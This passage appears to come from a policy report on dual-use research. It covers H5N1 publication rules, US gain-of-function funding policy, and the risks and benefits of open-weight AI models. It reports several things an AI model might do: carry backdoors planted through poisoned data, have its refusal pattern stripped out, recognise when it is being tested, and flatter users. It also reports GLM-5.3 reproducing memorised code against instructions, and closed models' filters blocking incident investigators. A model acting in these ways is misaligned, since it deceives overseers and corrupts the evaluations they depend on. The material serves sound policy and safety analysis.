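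If only deliberate misuse is considered, the papers probably helped attackers more than defenders, though not by much, since few people could use them. But Shevlane and Dafoe's framework deliberately leaves out other benefits. The majority was mainly concerned about a natural pandemic, and the published details could help officials spot a dangerous virus evolving in poultry without making such a pandemic more likely.

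The case for publishing the details therefore depends on how much they helped surveillance, and the record suggests they helped only modestly. The general finding that H5N1 could adapt to spread among mammals was probably more useful, since it gave governments a reason to prepare, and the board's original advice would have made that finding public. The board's plan might have been better than publishing the details if anyone had known how to carry it out.

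### Rules on funding risky research

The board also pointed out that the search for danger should start before a manuscript is finished. Since 2012 the US government has mostly tried to control such research earlier, by deciding which experiments to fund.

| Date | US action | Treatment of work that makes a flu virus more transmissible |
|---|---|---|
| March 2012 | First policy on dual-use research, covering 15 pathogens and toxins | Agencies review it for possible misuse |
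| February 2013 | Special funding criteria for H5N1 | Health officials review it before funding |
| October 2014 | Funding pause for certain work on influenza, SARS and MERS | No new federal money |
| December 2017 | New health department review | Money possible after a special review |
| May 2024 | Single policy to replace the earlier ones | Money possible after wider review |
| May 2025 | Executive order | Suspended |
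| July 2026 | New government-wide policy | Federal money forbidden if it meets the definition of dangerous work |

The 2014 pause followed accidents in government laboratories. CDC staff had possibly exposed dozens of colleagues to live anthrax and had sent out a flu sample contaminated with H5N1, and Food and Drug Administration staff had found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storage room on the NIH campus. The pause stopped 21 projects, but NIH later let ten of them continue.

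Under the 2017 rules, a health department panel weighed risks and benefits before NIH could fund a project. Two members of the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's scientific working group called the principles reasonable but wanted a stronger review process. The panel met in private, and the public learned that it had approved new work by Kawaoka and Fouchier only when *Science* reported it in 2019. The May 2024 policy covered more experiments and pathogens. Zimmer and Mueller (2024) reported that Lipsitch gave it an A minus but was disappointed that the public would still not get detailed information about risky projects.

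That policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order that suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and called for a replacement policy within 120 days. The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), is dated 20 July 2026, more than a year after the order.

The new policy drops the lists of pathogens and covers any biological agent that can cause harm. It bars federal agencies from funding research that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving one of seven outcomes, if the research could also have serious consequences for society. The outcomes include making an agent more transmissible, changing which species it infects, helping it resist treatment and recreating an extinct one. The H5N1 studies would almost certainly fall under this ban,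 as the virologist Wain-Hobson (2026) says with approval in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*.

If research only has the potential to produce such an outcome, a single independent body must review it before an agency can fund it. Scientists must state in writing whether their proposals fall into either category, and the reviewers may check up to a quarter of the statements that they do not each year. Scientists who find that ongoing work may have become dangerous must stop immediately and report it within 24 hours. Violators can lose their grants and be barred from federal life sciences funding for up to five years.

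Scientists object mostly to the vague definitions. Lipsitch, who has long called for stricter controls, said that the policy could turn out anywhere "from too permissive to too restrictive", according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. Before an experiment, a researcher has to judge whether a bad result is a "substantial risk", a "non-trivial likelihood" or merely possible, and that judgment determines the experiment's category. The suspensions in 2025 show how broad the restrictions can be. About half of the 40 suspended projects concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese-language report.

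The policy's reach still depends on federal money, as that of NIH's gene splicing guidelines did in 1976. Unlike them, it requires institutions that take such money to report privately funded work of this kind, but stopping that work would need a new law. It also exempts purely computational research, including the design of new biological agents, unless foreign people or institutions on a government list of concern are involved. The policy does little about publication beyond suggesting that journals consider stricter review for risky papers and letting funders require scientists to warn a journal before submitting one.

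NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) gives agencies 120 days to issue detailed instructions in one passage and 180 in another. The 120-day deadline passed on 17 November 2026. Later that month, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of regulatory changes, still told researchers to watch for guidance and described the flagged NIH projects as paused.

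The same list shows the government tightening control over materials. From July 2027, scientists with NIH grants will have to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that follow a national screening policy, which is meant to catch orders for dangerous sequences. Unlike a published method, a DNA order goes through a company that can refuse it. The rule applies only to grant holders, though, and someone who wanted to misuse the H5N1 papers could look for a supplier that does not screen.

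## Open-weight AI models: outside scrutiny and competition

The H5N1 papers described a method that only skilled virologists could use. A company that releases an AI model's weights gives away the finished product, which anyone with suitable hardware can run. That includes criminals, but the release also lets outsiders test the model and competitors sell it.

### Why nobody can read weights

A programmer who reads source code can follow what each line does. Neel Mehta found Heartbleed that way. Weights have no lines to follow. A language model turns its input into long lists of numbers and passes them through dozens of layers. In simplified form, each layer computes

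$$y = f(Wx),$$

where $x$ is the list coming in, $W$ is a table of weights and $f$ is a simple fixed function. Training adjusts all the weights together, by tiny amounts, until the model predicts text well. Nobody decides what any single weight is for, and most of them contribute a little to many unrelated abilities. Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has about a trillion.

Outsiders with the weights can still do things that a service doesn't allow. They can run the model without the filters that companies usually put around it. They can also record the activations, which are the numbers that pass between the model's layers, and change them to see what happens.

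In 2024 Andy Arditi and colleagues studied 13 open-weight chat models. In each one, refusing a harmful request depended on a single pattern in the model's internal activations. When they removed the pattern, the models answered requests they would normally refuse, and when they added it, the models refused harmless ones. Someone with only a chat window could have learned that safety training sometimes fails, but not that refusal depended on a single pattern that could be removed.

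| What an outsider wants to know | Through a service | With the weights | With the weights, training data and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the model answers a prompt | Yes, but mixed with the effect of the owner's filters | Yes | Yes |
| Whether last year's result still holds | Only if the owner still runs that version | Yes | Yes |
| What happens inside the model during an answer | Usually not | Yes, though it is hard to interpret | Yes, though it is hard to interpret |
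| Which training material caused a behaviour | No | Seldom | Often, if someone pays to retrain |

Many useful tests require only the ability to send prompts to a model. In January 2025 Cisco sent 50 harmful prompts to DeepSeek-R1, a new open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and reported that the model blocked none of them. Cisco could test OpenAI's o1-preview, a closed model, just as easily, and it failed to block 26% of the prompts.

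### DeepSeek-R1 and political topics

In November 2025, the security firm CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek-R1 wrote less secure code when prompts contained some politically sensitive details. Its researchers asked the model to write programs and varied details that should not matter, such as who the customer was. They ran the released weights so that the filters on DeepSeek's own service could not affect the results. About 19% of the programs had a serious security flaw when the prompt contained no politically sensitive detail. The share rose to 27.2% when the prompt said the program was for an industrial control system in Tibet.

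The model also refused about 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, a religious movement that China bans. It often planned the whole program in its visible reasoning before refusing. No outside filter was running, so the refusals must have come from the weights.

CrowdStrike suggested that DeepSeek had trained the model to follow the official line on politics, and that this training had made it behave worse whenever political topics came up. It did not claim that anybody had planted the flaws on purpose. Its explanation is plausible, but outsiders can't check it without DeepSeek's training data. They can, however, repeat the test on the same weights. The US House Homeland Security and China Select Committees (2026) cited the study when they asked Airbnb to explain its use of Chinese models.

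### Hidden backdoors

A backdoor in a model is a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a certain trigger. In January 2024 Anthropic researchers described a model they had trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave 2024. Ordinary safety training did not remove the backdoor, and training the model on prompts that provoked the bad behaviour sometimes left the backdoor better hidden.

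Someone other than the developer could also plant a backdoor in a model. In October 2025 Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that 250 planted documents in the training data were enough to create a simple one. About the same number was enough for models with 600 million weights and with 13 billion. The backdoor only made the models produce gibberish, and nobody knows whether more harmful behaviour would be as easy to plant.

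Testers can't find a backdoor by trying every trigger. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If a model knows 100,000 tokens and the trigger is five tokens long, there are

$$100{,}000^5 = 10^{25}$$

possibilities, about eight times as many as there are 80-bit encryption keys.

Access to a model's weights offers shortcuts for detecting backdoors. In April 2024 Anthropic found that a simple test on the activations could predict almost perfectly when models it had backdoored itself were about to misbehave. In February 2026 Microsoft researchers published a scanner that works without the trigger being known in advance. A backdoored model tends to memorise the examples that planted the backdoor, so the scanner first gets the model to repeat fragments of its training text. It then searches those fragments for phrases that change the model's attention patterns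 and output in a characteristic way.

Both methods have serious limits. The Anthropic researchers had built the backdoors themselves, and nobody knows whether a backdoor that arose naturally or was designed by a skilled attacker would look the same. Microsoft tested its scanner on models of up to 14 billion weights, about a seventieth the size of Kimi K2.5. The scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same output, so it could easily miss a backdoor that makes a model write insecure code in many different ways.

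Outside scrutiny also has a theoretical limit. In 2022 Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that whoever trains a model to sort inputs into categories can plant a backdoor that nobody could feasibly find by testing inputs. For one simple type of model, they showed that even someone with the weights couldn't feasibly find it. As with the XZ backdoor, only someone with the secret key could use it. Nobody has shown that the proof about inspecting weights extends to ordinary language models, but a scan that finds nothing doesn't guarantee that a model has no backdoor.

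The House Homeland Security and China Select Committees (2026) warned in a joint report on Chinese models, published on 20 November 2026, that ordinary evaluations may not detect how these models differ from American ones. Uren (2026), writing for the national security site Lawfare, called this warning "a bit handwavy", since any AI system may carry risks that are hard to detect. His objection is reasonable, and nobody has publicly shown a deliberate backdoor in a major Chinese model. But the CrowdStrike result shows that a politically sensitive prompt can lower the quality of the code a model writes, even if nobody intended it to.

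Hidden behaviour is a problem for closed models as well. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the *International AI Safety Report* that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so a dangerous ability could escape notice before release. Researchers who have the weights can look for the activations associated with recognising a test and suppress them, whereas users of a closed model have to rely on its owner to do so.

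### Models with open training data

Some developers publish more than a model's weights. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit in Seattle, releases its OLMo models with their training data, code and copies of the model saved during training. Its tool OLMoTrace quickly finds passages in the training data that contain the same strings of words as a model's answer. A match doesn't prove that the passage caused the answer, but it gives researchers a place to start looking.

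Open data has allowed outsiders to find at least one serious error. LAION, a German non-profit, had published a list of links to more than five billion images, which developers used to train image generators such as Stable Diffusion. In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that the list included links to more than 1,000 confirmed images of child sexual abuse. LAION withdrew the list and, in August 2024, issued a cleaned version. Developers of closed image generators may have collected similar material, but outsiders had no list to check.

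Safety research also slows when developers don't share information about their data. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), some studies found that removing texts about biological weapons from the training data greatly reduced a model's knowledge of these weapons. Another study found that one version of this filtering did not work on gpt-oss, OpenAI's family of open-weight models. It is hard to tell why the results differ, because developers often don't say how much data they removed or how much computing power they used for filtering.

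Fully open models tend to be small. The largest OLMo model of November 2025 has 32 billion weights, so studying it might not reveal flaws that appear only in much larger models. Companies that train larger models rarely publish their data, partly because they fear copyright lawsuits.

### Repairing a released model

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and people outside the company soon found that it flattered users and encouraged some of them to harm themselves. OpenAI restored the previous version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people download more than 3 million times a month. If someone found a similar flaw in that model, OpenAI could publish a better one but could not change the copies people had already downloaded.

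Outsiders can, however, repair their own copies without the owner's agreement. In February 2025 the search company Perplexity released a version of DeepSeek-R1 that it had trained further to answer questions the original avoided for political reasons. DeepSeek had shown no interest in making that change. People who kept the original still had the old behaviour, just as websites stayed vulnerable if their owners never installed the Heartbleed fix.

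Many users don't know which model they have. Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models, hosts more than 100,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen, according to *Two Loops* (2026), a paper from the USCC, a commission that advises Congress on China. A flaw in the original may survive in any of them. Somebody who buys a product containing one may never hear about the flaw, just as owners of some closed products didn't know those products depended on OpenSSL.

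### Hugging Face's investigation

In July 2026 Hugging Face discovered that AI agents had broken into its systems over a weekend. Its staff wanted to use AI models to sort through a log of more than 17,000 events. They first tried leading closed models, but the log contained many real attack commands, and the providers' safety filters blocked the requests. The filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The staff then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on their own machines and finished in hours what would usually take days.

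The closed models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, according to Fortune (2026), and the attackers turned out to be models from OpenAI, a closed developer. A Chinese open-weight model helped the victim investigate the attack. The US government had put Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, on a trade blacklist.

Hugging Face's business depends on open models, so it had reason to publicise the story, but it wrote that the episode was no argument against safety measures on closed models. It advised defenders to have a capable model of their own ready before an attack. AI companies could also solve part of the problem by vetting known defenders in advance and giving them fewer restrictions, as Anthropic did in Project Glasswing. A victim would still have to send its log to another company, however, and in this case the log referred to stolen credentials. Using GLM-5.2 kept that data in-house.

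A small firm without suitable hardware would have gained less from the same weights.

### Prices

When a developer releases a model's weights, other companies can usually sell access to it, so competition should push the price down towards the cost of running it. Only the owner can set the price of a closed model.

The price gap is large, but estimates of it vary widely. According to *China's cheap AI flood*, by Sinolytics, a consultancy that studies China, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 costs $25 per million tokens of output, 89 times as much as DeepSeek V4 Flash at $0.28. That compares a flagship with a small, fast model. The House committees give a gap of up to 30 times. Analysts at OpenRouter, an American service that passes requests on to many models, say that Chinese open-weight models usually cost 60% to 90% less than the American flagships, which means the flagships cost 2.5 to 10 times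 as much. That range is probably the best guide to what a typical customer saves, though it leaves out the extra attempts that a weaker model may need. Companies that run a model themselves pay for hardware instead, and Uren notes that the committees did not estimate that cost.

Openness is only one reason for the low prices. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese industry, told Congress that Chinese developers have had to design models that need less computing power because they have fewer chips. DeepSeek published one such design and Z.ai adopted it, so in this case openness directly helped a competitor. The House committees add that leading Chinese developers are making heavy losses with support from state funds. Closed models have become cheaper too. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an estimate that the cost of running a system as good as GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT,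 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024.

The House committees also accuse Chinese developers of distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another. US agencies concluded in September 2026 that six leading Chinese developers had distilled American models on an industrial scale, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). If so, the low prices partly reflect research that American companies paid for, and Schumpeter's worry about who will fund the next invention applies. Most of the agencies' evidence is not public, so it is hard to say how much the Chinese developers would have achieved without distillation.

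### Who uses open-weight models

In August 2026, 60% of the tokens that Americans requested through OpenRouter went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. This doesn't mean that these models earned 60% of the money. If each open-weight token cost 90% less than a closed one, their share of spending would be

$$\frac{0.6 \times 0.1}{0.6 \times 0.1 + 0.4} \approx 13\%,$$

and if each cost 60% less, it would be about 38%.

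OpenRouter's data is also skewed because its customers are more often independent developers than large companies. But it excludes models that companies download and run privately, so the House committees think such figures could greatly understate the use of Chinese models. Chinese models also made up 41% of the past year's downloads on the leading site for open models, although automated systems download the same model many times.

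An earlier OpenRouter study led to headlines such as ARY News' *Chinese open-source AI models capture nearly 30% of global usage*. Their share was that high only in the best weeks of 2025 and averaged about 13% over the year. More usefully, the study found growing competition among open models. DeepSeek dominated the group at the end of 2024, but a year later no single model had more than a quarter of their usage. New competitors had appeared, and older companies had changed strategy. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* describes how Baidu, which had kept its models closed, began releasing weights.

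### Airbnb, DoorDash and Cursor

The House committees opened their investigation in April 2026 and looked closely at three American companies. They described the three as illustrative examples, so the cases can't show how common such use is.

Airbnb runs customised versions of Qwen on servers in the United States. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. Airbnb told the committees that closed models offered "limited flexibility" for adapting them to its own data. It also told CNBC that it mainly uses American models.

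The food delivery company DoorDash had approved and deployed 25 families of Chinese models, spending at least $5,000 on computing for each. The minimum total of $125,000 is small for a company of its size, though the actual total may be much higher. DoorDash estimated that it would need up to six months to replace one model built into a larger system but could drop most of the others almost immediately, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Neither DoorDash nor Airbnb had paid a Chinese developer or signed a contract with one.

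Anysphere, which makes the popular programming tool Cursor, built its model Composer 2 by training Kimi K2.5 further. The public learned this only after an independent developer identified the original model. The company has since told the committees that it will explore phasing out Chinese models because of "geopolitical risk", according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*.

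These cases support the market-power claim fairly well. A company with a few million dollars could not have trained a model like Kimi K2.5 from scratch, but Anysphere could start from a nearly finished one and compete with the largest AI companies in coding tools. Airbnb could adapt a model without asking its maker. Phone makers that wanted to leave Google risked losing the Play Store on all their devices, while DoorDash could switch models for most of its uses at once.

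The committees compare Chinese models to the cheap Huawei and ZTE equipment that small American phone companies bought despite official warnings. Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to remove that equipment. The committees argue that a model is harder to trace than a radio on a mast because people can rename it and build it into other products, and Composer 2 shows they are right. But a model is also easier to replace, at least in the uses DoorDash described, and the committees accept that running it on American servers greatly reduces the risk of sending data to China.

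Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, sees the low prices as a state-backed attempt to kill competition. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, quotes his prediction that companies will "as always, ignore security and safety issues" to save money. DoorDash, however, told the committees that it treated all the models' output as untrusted and checked that nobody had altered the files. That check catches tampering after release, but it can't reveal what the developer trained into the model.

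### Chips and cloud services

In 2024 David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West argued in *Nature* that open AI models would do little to weaken the largest technology companies. A few firms owned the data centres, the best data and the main software tools for building AI, and nearly everyone needed Nvidia's chips. People who built a product on a free model would therefore still have to pay these firms to run it.

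They were writing when Meta's Llama was the best-known family of open-weight models. Since then DeepSeek and Moonshot, neither a technology giant, have become serious competitors, so the market for models has opened up more than their argument suggested. They have been right so far that computing power is concentrated. Gomes cites estimates that the United States has about three-quarters of the world's computing power in AI clusters and China about 15%. He also cites a study that found only 30 countries had public cloud centres with the processors AI needs.

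Gomes adds that cheap access to a model through somebody else's service still leaves users dependent, because they exchange a shortage of hardware for reliance on a foreign platform. Small models partly solve this problem. In February 2026 Alibaba released compressed versions of Qwen3.5 that people can run on their own computers. Users of these models don't need a cloud company, but they do without the abilities of the largest models.

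Openness has therefore lowered prices most in the part of the business that outsiders can copy. It has had much less effect on chips and data centres. The makers of the best closed models can still charge a premium as long as they stay ahead.

### Dependence on Chinese developers

Users could also end up depending on Chinese companies instead of American ones. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) describes a strategy of giving away the weights and selling the services around them. The House committees quote researchers at a Chinese state academy who described China's approach as combining cheap technology exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". The committees also report that some newer Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate a separate agreement.

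Ding and Anderson's *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* reports that Alibaba released its latest flagship Qwen model without its weights in November 2026. The month before, China's commerce ministry had proposed rules that could restrict the use of "world-leading" models abroad. Airbnb can keep running the Qwen models it already has, and nobody can raise their price. But models become outdated quickly, and a company that wants the next one may have to accept new terms. Bostrom pointed out in 2017 that a developer can stop sharing whenever it likes.

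The danger of foreign dependence on Chinese models is easy to exaggerate. Qian argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that Americans often mistake Chinese ambitions for achievements and treat a few examples as typical. A plan to make foreigners dependent does not show that they are, and several Chinese developers are competing for the same users. If Alibaba stops releasing Qwen's weights, a customer can move to a model from Moonshot or Z.ai, unless Beijing restricts all of them at once.

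American models would be a better safeguard, but the highest-placed American open-weight model came only tenth in the ranking the committees used, behind six Chinese ones. The committees want the government to help American developers catch up by giving them computing power, which Widder and colleagues said open models could not provide, and lawful access to the best American models for training. OpenAI and Anthropic are unlikely to welcome the second proposal.

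## GLM-5.3 and the misuse of open-weight AI models

Hugging Face used Z.ai's GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in. A month later, Z.ai announced its successor, GLM-5.3, which was much better at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. Several outside organisations have since measured its capabilities, so the proliferation claim is easier to examine for GLM-5.3 than for most AI models.

### Two weeks' delay

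Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights for about two weeks while it finished security tests and strengthened the safeguards. A few launch partners got access in the meantime. Baptista and Chen report for Reuters that Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, knew of no earlier case of a Chinese laboratory publicly delaying weights for safety reasons.

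Z.ai trained the model to refuse malicious tasks, screened risky requests and monitored the model's work. It also said only verified users would get the most sensitive functions. Apart from the training, these protections work only on a service that Z.ai runs. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that Z.ai acknowledged it could not control how people changed or used the weights once they were public. Maintainers needed about two weeks to fix a serious bug during Project Glasswing, so the short delay gave the partners time for roughly one round of repairs.

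GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, and all its gains came from further training. Z.ai's model page, *GLM-5.3*, describes the cyber ability as "emergent" and says it developed faster than expected. But Axios reports that Z.ai deliberately had the model practise security tasks, so the company must have expected some improvement, even if the speed may have surprised it.

The model has 753 billion weights. At one byte each, they take up about 753 gigabytes, which requires at least six of Nvidia's H200 processors. A home computer has far too little memory, but a criminal group could rent the hardware. By 6 September the model page showed 410,074 downloads in the previous month, though automated downloads inflate such counts.

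A licence adds little protection against misuse. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Z.ai released a model with 320 billion weights under the permissive MIT licence. That is less than half the size of the full model, so the article may describe a smaller version. The House committees found that some newer Chinese licences make large companies negotiate separate terms, which can earn the developer money but won't stop criminals, who will ignore the licence.

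Z.ai presented GLM-5.3 as a tool for defenders. SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) reports that the company found 2,436 flaws, some about 40 years old, in 269 projects. SC Media says 1,097 were of medium to high severity, whereas Axios says more than 1,000 were high or critical. Both figures are Z.ai's own. When people checked flaws that Anthropic's model had rated high or critical, only about 62% kept that rating, so Z.ai's count may also shrink.

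Z.ai also offered to scan open source projects for their maintainers, arguing that a few closed developers should not control the best defensive tools. This is a fair criticism of Project Glasswing, which left out most of the volunteers who maintain widely used code, even though they were already struggling to fix the bugs they knew about.

### What the tests found

Z.ai published its own scores with the announcement, and nobody had verified them at that point. They included CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find known flaws in real code, and ExploitBench, which tests the harder step of turning a flaw into a working attack. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that tests AI models, describes ExploitBench in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). The model gets 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript, together with the patch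 for each. It then builds the most powerful attack it can and scores points for up to 16 abilities, from triggering a crash to running arbitrary code.

CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September. Anthropic published *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) on 29 September. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) gives many of Anthropic's figures. Irregular, a security firm that also tests models for American laboratories, released a report in late October. *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, summarises it.

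| Tester | What it measured | GLM-5.3 | Closed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | Known flaws found (CyberGym) | 84.5% | 83.8%, Mythos 5 |
| Z.ai | Points for building attacks (ExploitBench) | 54.4% | 78.0%, Mythos 5 |
| Anthropic | Complete attacks (ExploitBench) | 50 of 410 attempts | 56 of 410, Mythos Preview |
| Irregular | Multi-stage break-ins completed at least once | 3 of 13 | 9 of 10, GPT-6 Astra, on a different set |

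Mythos 5 is the successor to Mythos Preview, and Anthropic restricts access to both. GLM-5.3 was well behind Mythos 5 at building attacks but about level with Mythos Preview. The gap between 50 and 56 successes is 1.5 percentage points. If the attempts were independent, the standard error of that gap would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.129 \times 0.871}{410}} \approx 0.023,$$

or 2.3 points, so chance alone could easily explain it. Repeated attempts on the same flaw are not really independent, which makes the comparison less precise still.

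Other measurements are consistent with this. In July CAISI had scored Mythos Preview at 57.2% on its own version of ExploitBench, close to the 54.4% that Z.ai later claimed for GLM-5.3. Japan's AI Safety Institute reported on 30 October that GLM-5.3's ability to develop attacks was more than double its predecessor's, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026, in Japanese). Z.ai had made the same claim.

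Anthropic ran a harder test of its own, in which GLM-5.3 took full control of the target program in 4 of 100 tasks. GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 did so in none. Researchers also worked with the model to look for unknown flaws. In one session it found several in a browser and combined them into an attack that could read files on the computer of anyone who visited a malicious page. A smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash, built an attack from two known flaws in eight hours, for $20.40 and with 20 minutes of human work. Anthropic also found that attackers could remove GLM-5.3's safeguards cheaply.

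Anthropic sells a closed rival to GLM-5.3 and therefore has a commercial interest in the conclusion that open models are dangerous. So does OpenAI, whose president, Greg Brockman, warned about open cyber models three days after Z.ai's announcement. Still, CAISI, Irregular and the Japanese institute all found a large improvement, and Z.ai also reported one. Fasano and colleagues acknowledge that the model can help defenders.

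Irregular's report gives a reason to distrust high scores. GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproduced code from memory after Irregular had told it not to. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that memorised code contributed to about 80% of the successful bug-finding runs that Irregular examined. Recalling a flaw from training data does not show that a model can find a new one. This weakens the CyberGym result in particular, because CyberGym consists of known flaws. Memory explains less of Anthropic's browser session, where the flaws were unknown.

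Z.ai did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about Irregular's findings.

### What a lag buys

If open models stay behind closed ones, defenders with access to the closed ones have time to prepare. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measured this lag in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026. On 70 short tasks ranging from beginner to expert level, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it. In a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which AISI estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as a closed model released nearly seven months before it.

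AISI therefore put the lag at 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it has run fewer tests of that kind. The simulated networks also have nobody monitoring them for intruders, which makes every model look more capable than it would on a monitored network.

These figures do not cover GLM-5.3. CAISI put that model about four months behind the leading American systems, according to The Straits Times. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written by Barry for the research organisation Epoch AI, gives a longer estimate. A disagreement of two or three months is not surprising, because the two estimates use different tests and closed models improve in jumps. AISI had warned that its July result did not predict whether open models would repeat the leap that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.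 On Anthropic's ExploitBench figures, GLM-5.3 matched Mythos Preview's part of that leap within five months.

The lag can be misleading when applied to an ordinary criminal. CAISI switched off the filters around closed models to measure their full ability, but the public versions keep them. For a criminal who could never get access to Mythos Preview and was repeatedly blocked by the filters on other closed models, GLM-5.3 may be the first model of that strength they can use freely.

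The lag helps only if people repair flaws during it. Let $L$ be the lag, $m$ the time a maintainer takes to write a fix, and $u$ the time users take to install it. Defenders must then find the flaw within

$$L - m - u$$

of getting the closed model. The table assumes that users need one month to install a fix.

| Lag | Time to find a flaw if the fix takes two weeks | Time to find a flaw if the fix takes 90 days |
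|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2.5 months | None |
| 7 months | 5.5 months | 3 months |

The two-week figure is again the Glasswing average, and 90 days is the normal limit in Anthropic's disclosure policy. With a four-month lag, a maintainer who takes all 90 days will finish too late, even if somebody reports the flaw on the first day. The assumption that users install the fix within a month is also optimistic, as the slow clean-up after Heartbleed showed. Many routers and industrial machines never get updates, so no lag is long enough to protect them.

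A commentary in Lawfare goes further, calling keeping such models from bad actors an "unwinnable battle" and arguing that governments should concentrate on defences. That seems right for models already released, but delay can still help because it gives defenders more time to find and fix flaws.

### The marginal-risk framework

A model's dangerous abilities do not by themselves show how much harm its release adds. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues proposed a six-step method for assessing that added harm in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024).

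1. Identify the threat: who would attack whom, and how.
2. Estimate the existing risk, meaning how much of this harm people can already do with search engines, ordinary software and closed models.
3. Describe the existing defences, such as software updates, filters and the police.
4. Look for evidence of marginal risk by comparing what attackers achieve with the open model against what they achieved without it.
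5. Ask how easily defenders could adapt to the added risk.
6. State the assumptions and what remains uncertain.

Kapoor and colleagues applied these steps to earlier studies of misuse and found that, for most threats, there was too little research to determine how much risk open models added. Even the first step is often done vaguely. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a master's thesis from Tsinghua University, Zhang (2026) argues that developers seldom say clearly which attackers they have in mind. Zhang suggests describing attackers by their technical skill, knowledge of the subject, organisation, equipment, money and time.

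An invented example shows why tests of ability cover only part of the fourth step. Suppose 100 gangs each have a 5% chance of a successful attack in a year, so five succeed. A new open model raises the chance to 6% and attracts 50 more gangs. Now nine succeed:

$$150 \times 0.06 - 100 \times 0.05 = 4.$$

The original gangs' better odds account for one extra attack, and the newcomers for three. Laboratory tests give some evidence about the rise from 5% to 6%, but very little about how many newcomers there will be.

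Price probably affects the number of newcomers. AISI compared the cost of tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Opus 4.6 cost $15.17. DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28, while the closed model it roughly matched cost $12.50, so an attacker could afford about 45 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with the closed model.

The choice of baseline causes more trouble. Zhang notes that people need to agree on what to compare a model with, and often cannot. If each developer compares its model only with the latest open one, every release can look minor while the total risk keeps growing. Z.ai's own table gives ExploitBench scores of 24.4% for GLM-5.2 in June, 32.2% for Moonshot's Kimi K3 and 54.4% for GLM-5.3 in August. NIST also measured Kimi K3 at 32%. GLM-5.3 scored 22 percentage points higher than Kimi K3 but 30 points higher than GLM-5.2, which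 came out only about ten weeks earlier. Shevlane and Dafoe's advice about publishing, to ask what one would want the whole field to do, also applies here.

The table sets out the framework's earlier steps, and its fifth, for three kinds of misuse.

| | Cyberattack | Abusive images | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely users | Criminals and states that can rent or run servers | Anyone with a good home computer | People with some laboratory skill |
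| What they can do without open models | Buy attack tools, steal passwords, look for flaws by hand | Edit photographs, slowly and with skill | Read papers and textbooks, question closed models |
| Existing defences | Updates, monitoring, security staff | Lists of known images, removal, police work | Control of materials, difficulty of the work |
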